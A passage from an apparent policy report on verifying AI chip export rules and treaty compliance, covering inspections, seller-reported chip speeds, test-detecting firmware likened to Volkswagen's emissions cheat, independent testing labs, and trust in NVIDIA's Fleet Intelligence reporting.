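Companies would also worry about what inspectors might learn. The layout of a data centre and the names on its equipment can reveal commercial plans, and a rival state might send a spy as an inspector. The host could escort inspectors and forbid them to bring cameras, but those restrictions would also make it easier for the host to hide things.

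Pings and surprise visits seem the best place to start for enforcing anti-smuggling rules, since most smugglers want the chip to work normally and have no reason to alter its circuits. A treaty between rivals would need more protection against altered chips. Simple monitoring devices and on-site inspectors look more achievable for such a treaty than joint production, because they don't require either side to open its most advanced factories.

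### When the tester is also the seller

US export classification relies heavily on the seller's claims. The Commerce Department treats the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure as the chip's peak speed. Companies usually want to advertise high speeds, so they have little reason to understate them. But a company designing a chip to fall just below a limit does have a reason to understate its speed. The January 2026 rule therefore requires independent testing in the United States before the government will license such chips for China.

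A chip's firmware could recognise a standard speed test and slow the chip down until the test ends. Volkswagen's diesel cars had similar software, which recognised an official laboratory test and reduced emissions while it lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the deception by measuring emissions on the road. To guard against such cheating in chips, an independent laboratory should pick its own samples, buy some through ordinary dealers and run programs that the seller hasn't seen.

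Independence helps less with claims that an outsider can't measure. To confirm that a disabled block will stay off, the laboratory needs the seller's design files. To confirm that nobody kept a copy of a chip's private key, it needs evidence about how the factory created the key. The laboratory can look for contradictions, such as one chip appearing to answer from Singapore and Frankfurt at once, but this would catch only a careless forger.

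With Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA supplies the software and the customer uses it to produce evidence for BIS. The government has to trust NVIDIA to find problems that could reduce NVIDIA's own sales, and both the government and NVIDIA have to trust the customer not to tamper with the evidence. CSET recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest.

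That wouldn't satisfy every buyer. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over concerns that the H20 might allow remote tracking or shutdown. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any such back door, but no ordinary chip test could have confirmed this. A buyer who distrusts the US government has little reason to trust a laboratory that the government certifies. Under a treaty, each side would probably need its own laboratory, and both would still depend on the seller for the design files.
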